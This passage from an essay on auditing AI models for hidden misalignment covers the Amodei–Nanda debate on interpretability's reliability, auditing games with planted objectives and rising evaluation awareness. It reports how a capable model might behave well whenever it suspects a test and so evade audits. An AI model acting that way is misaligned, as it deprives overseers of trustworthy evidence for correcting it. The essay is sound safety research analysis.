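Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is closer to what an auditor of hidden behaviours looks for, and Anthropic makes a weaker claim about it. Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely. It lists as limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra system card after release, writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

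Outside reviewers can check this kind of reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. A reviewer may notice an unsupported step or a missing test, and preparing material for METR led Anthropic to the overlooked transcripts. But a reviewer, like the developer, has no list of the problems that really exist.

### How reliable interpretability can become

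The missing answers are central to a disagreement about what to expect from interpretability. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay describes a "brain scan" that would have a high chance of revealing problems such as deception or power-seeking. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most model problems with interpretability by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025).

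Nanda argues that current interpretability methods lose information and make errors, and that a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether the model is honest or the method missed something. He doesn't think black-box methods will be highly reliable either, since a capable model could behave well whenever it suspects a test. He concludes that developers should use interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

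The two agree that interpretability is valuable, and both would probably accept a well-confirmed positive finding, such as the Opus 4.6 audit's finding that faulty data caused the language switching. They differ mainly on whether a negative result could ever be strong evidence that a model is safe.

Amodei's essay cites an auditing game in which interpretability tools helped some teams find a planted problem. Evidence of reliable detection would have to include high success rates and few false alarms on many models whose problems arose during training, followed by years in which few serious problems that the audits had missed emerged in released models. Nanda's argument implies that there must also be some reason to believe the method would have noticed a kind of problem nobody had thought to test for, which more successes on planted behaviours wouldn't provide.

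The evidence so far is closer to Nanda's position. In Anthropic's own test, agents with an NLA but no access to training data usually failed to find a planted objective, and nobody has measured a detection rate for problems that arise naturally. This doesn't rule out high reliability, because audits with NLAs are very new and Nanda's argument is partly a prediction about methods that nobody has invented yet.

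At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team explains in its statement on a pragmatic vision for interpretability that it now prefers to start from a specific safety problem, measure progress on a task with a checkable result, and try simple methods first, such as prompts or linear probes. It would use a more complicated method only if the simple ones didn't work as well.

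Anthropic's published work has also moved towards tools, such as NLAs, that are useful in an audit before anyone fully understands the model. The scores for Mythos 5.2 go further by turning white-box readings into a figure that Anthropic can compare across models. Anthropic can then track trends, such as the rise in evaluation awareness from 32% to 43%, even though nobody knows how accurate any single reading is. The comparison is fair only if the tools work about as well on each new model as on the last.
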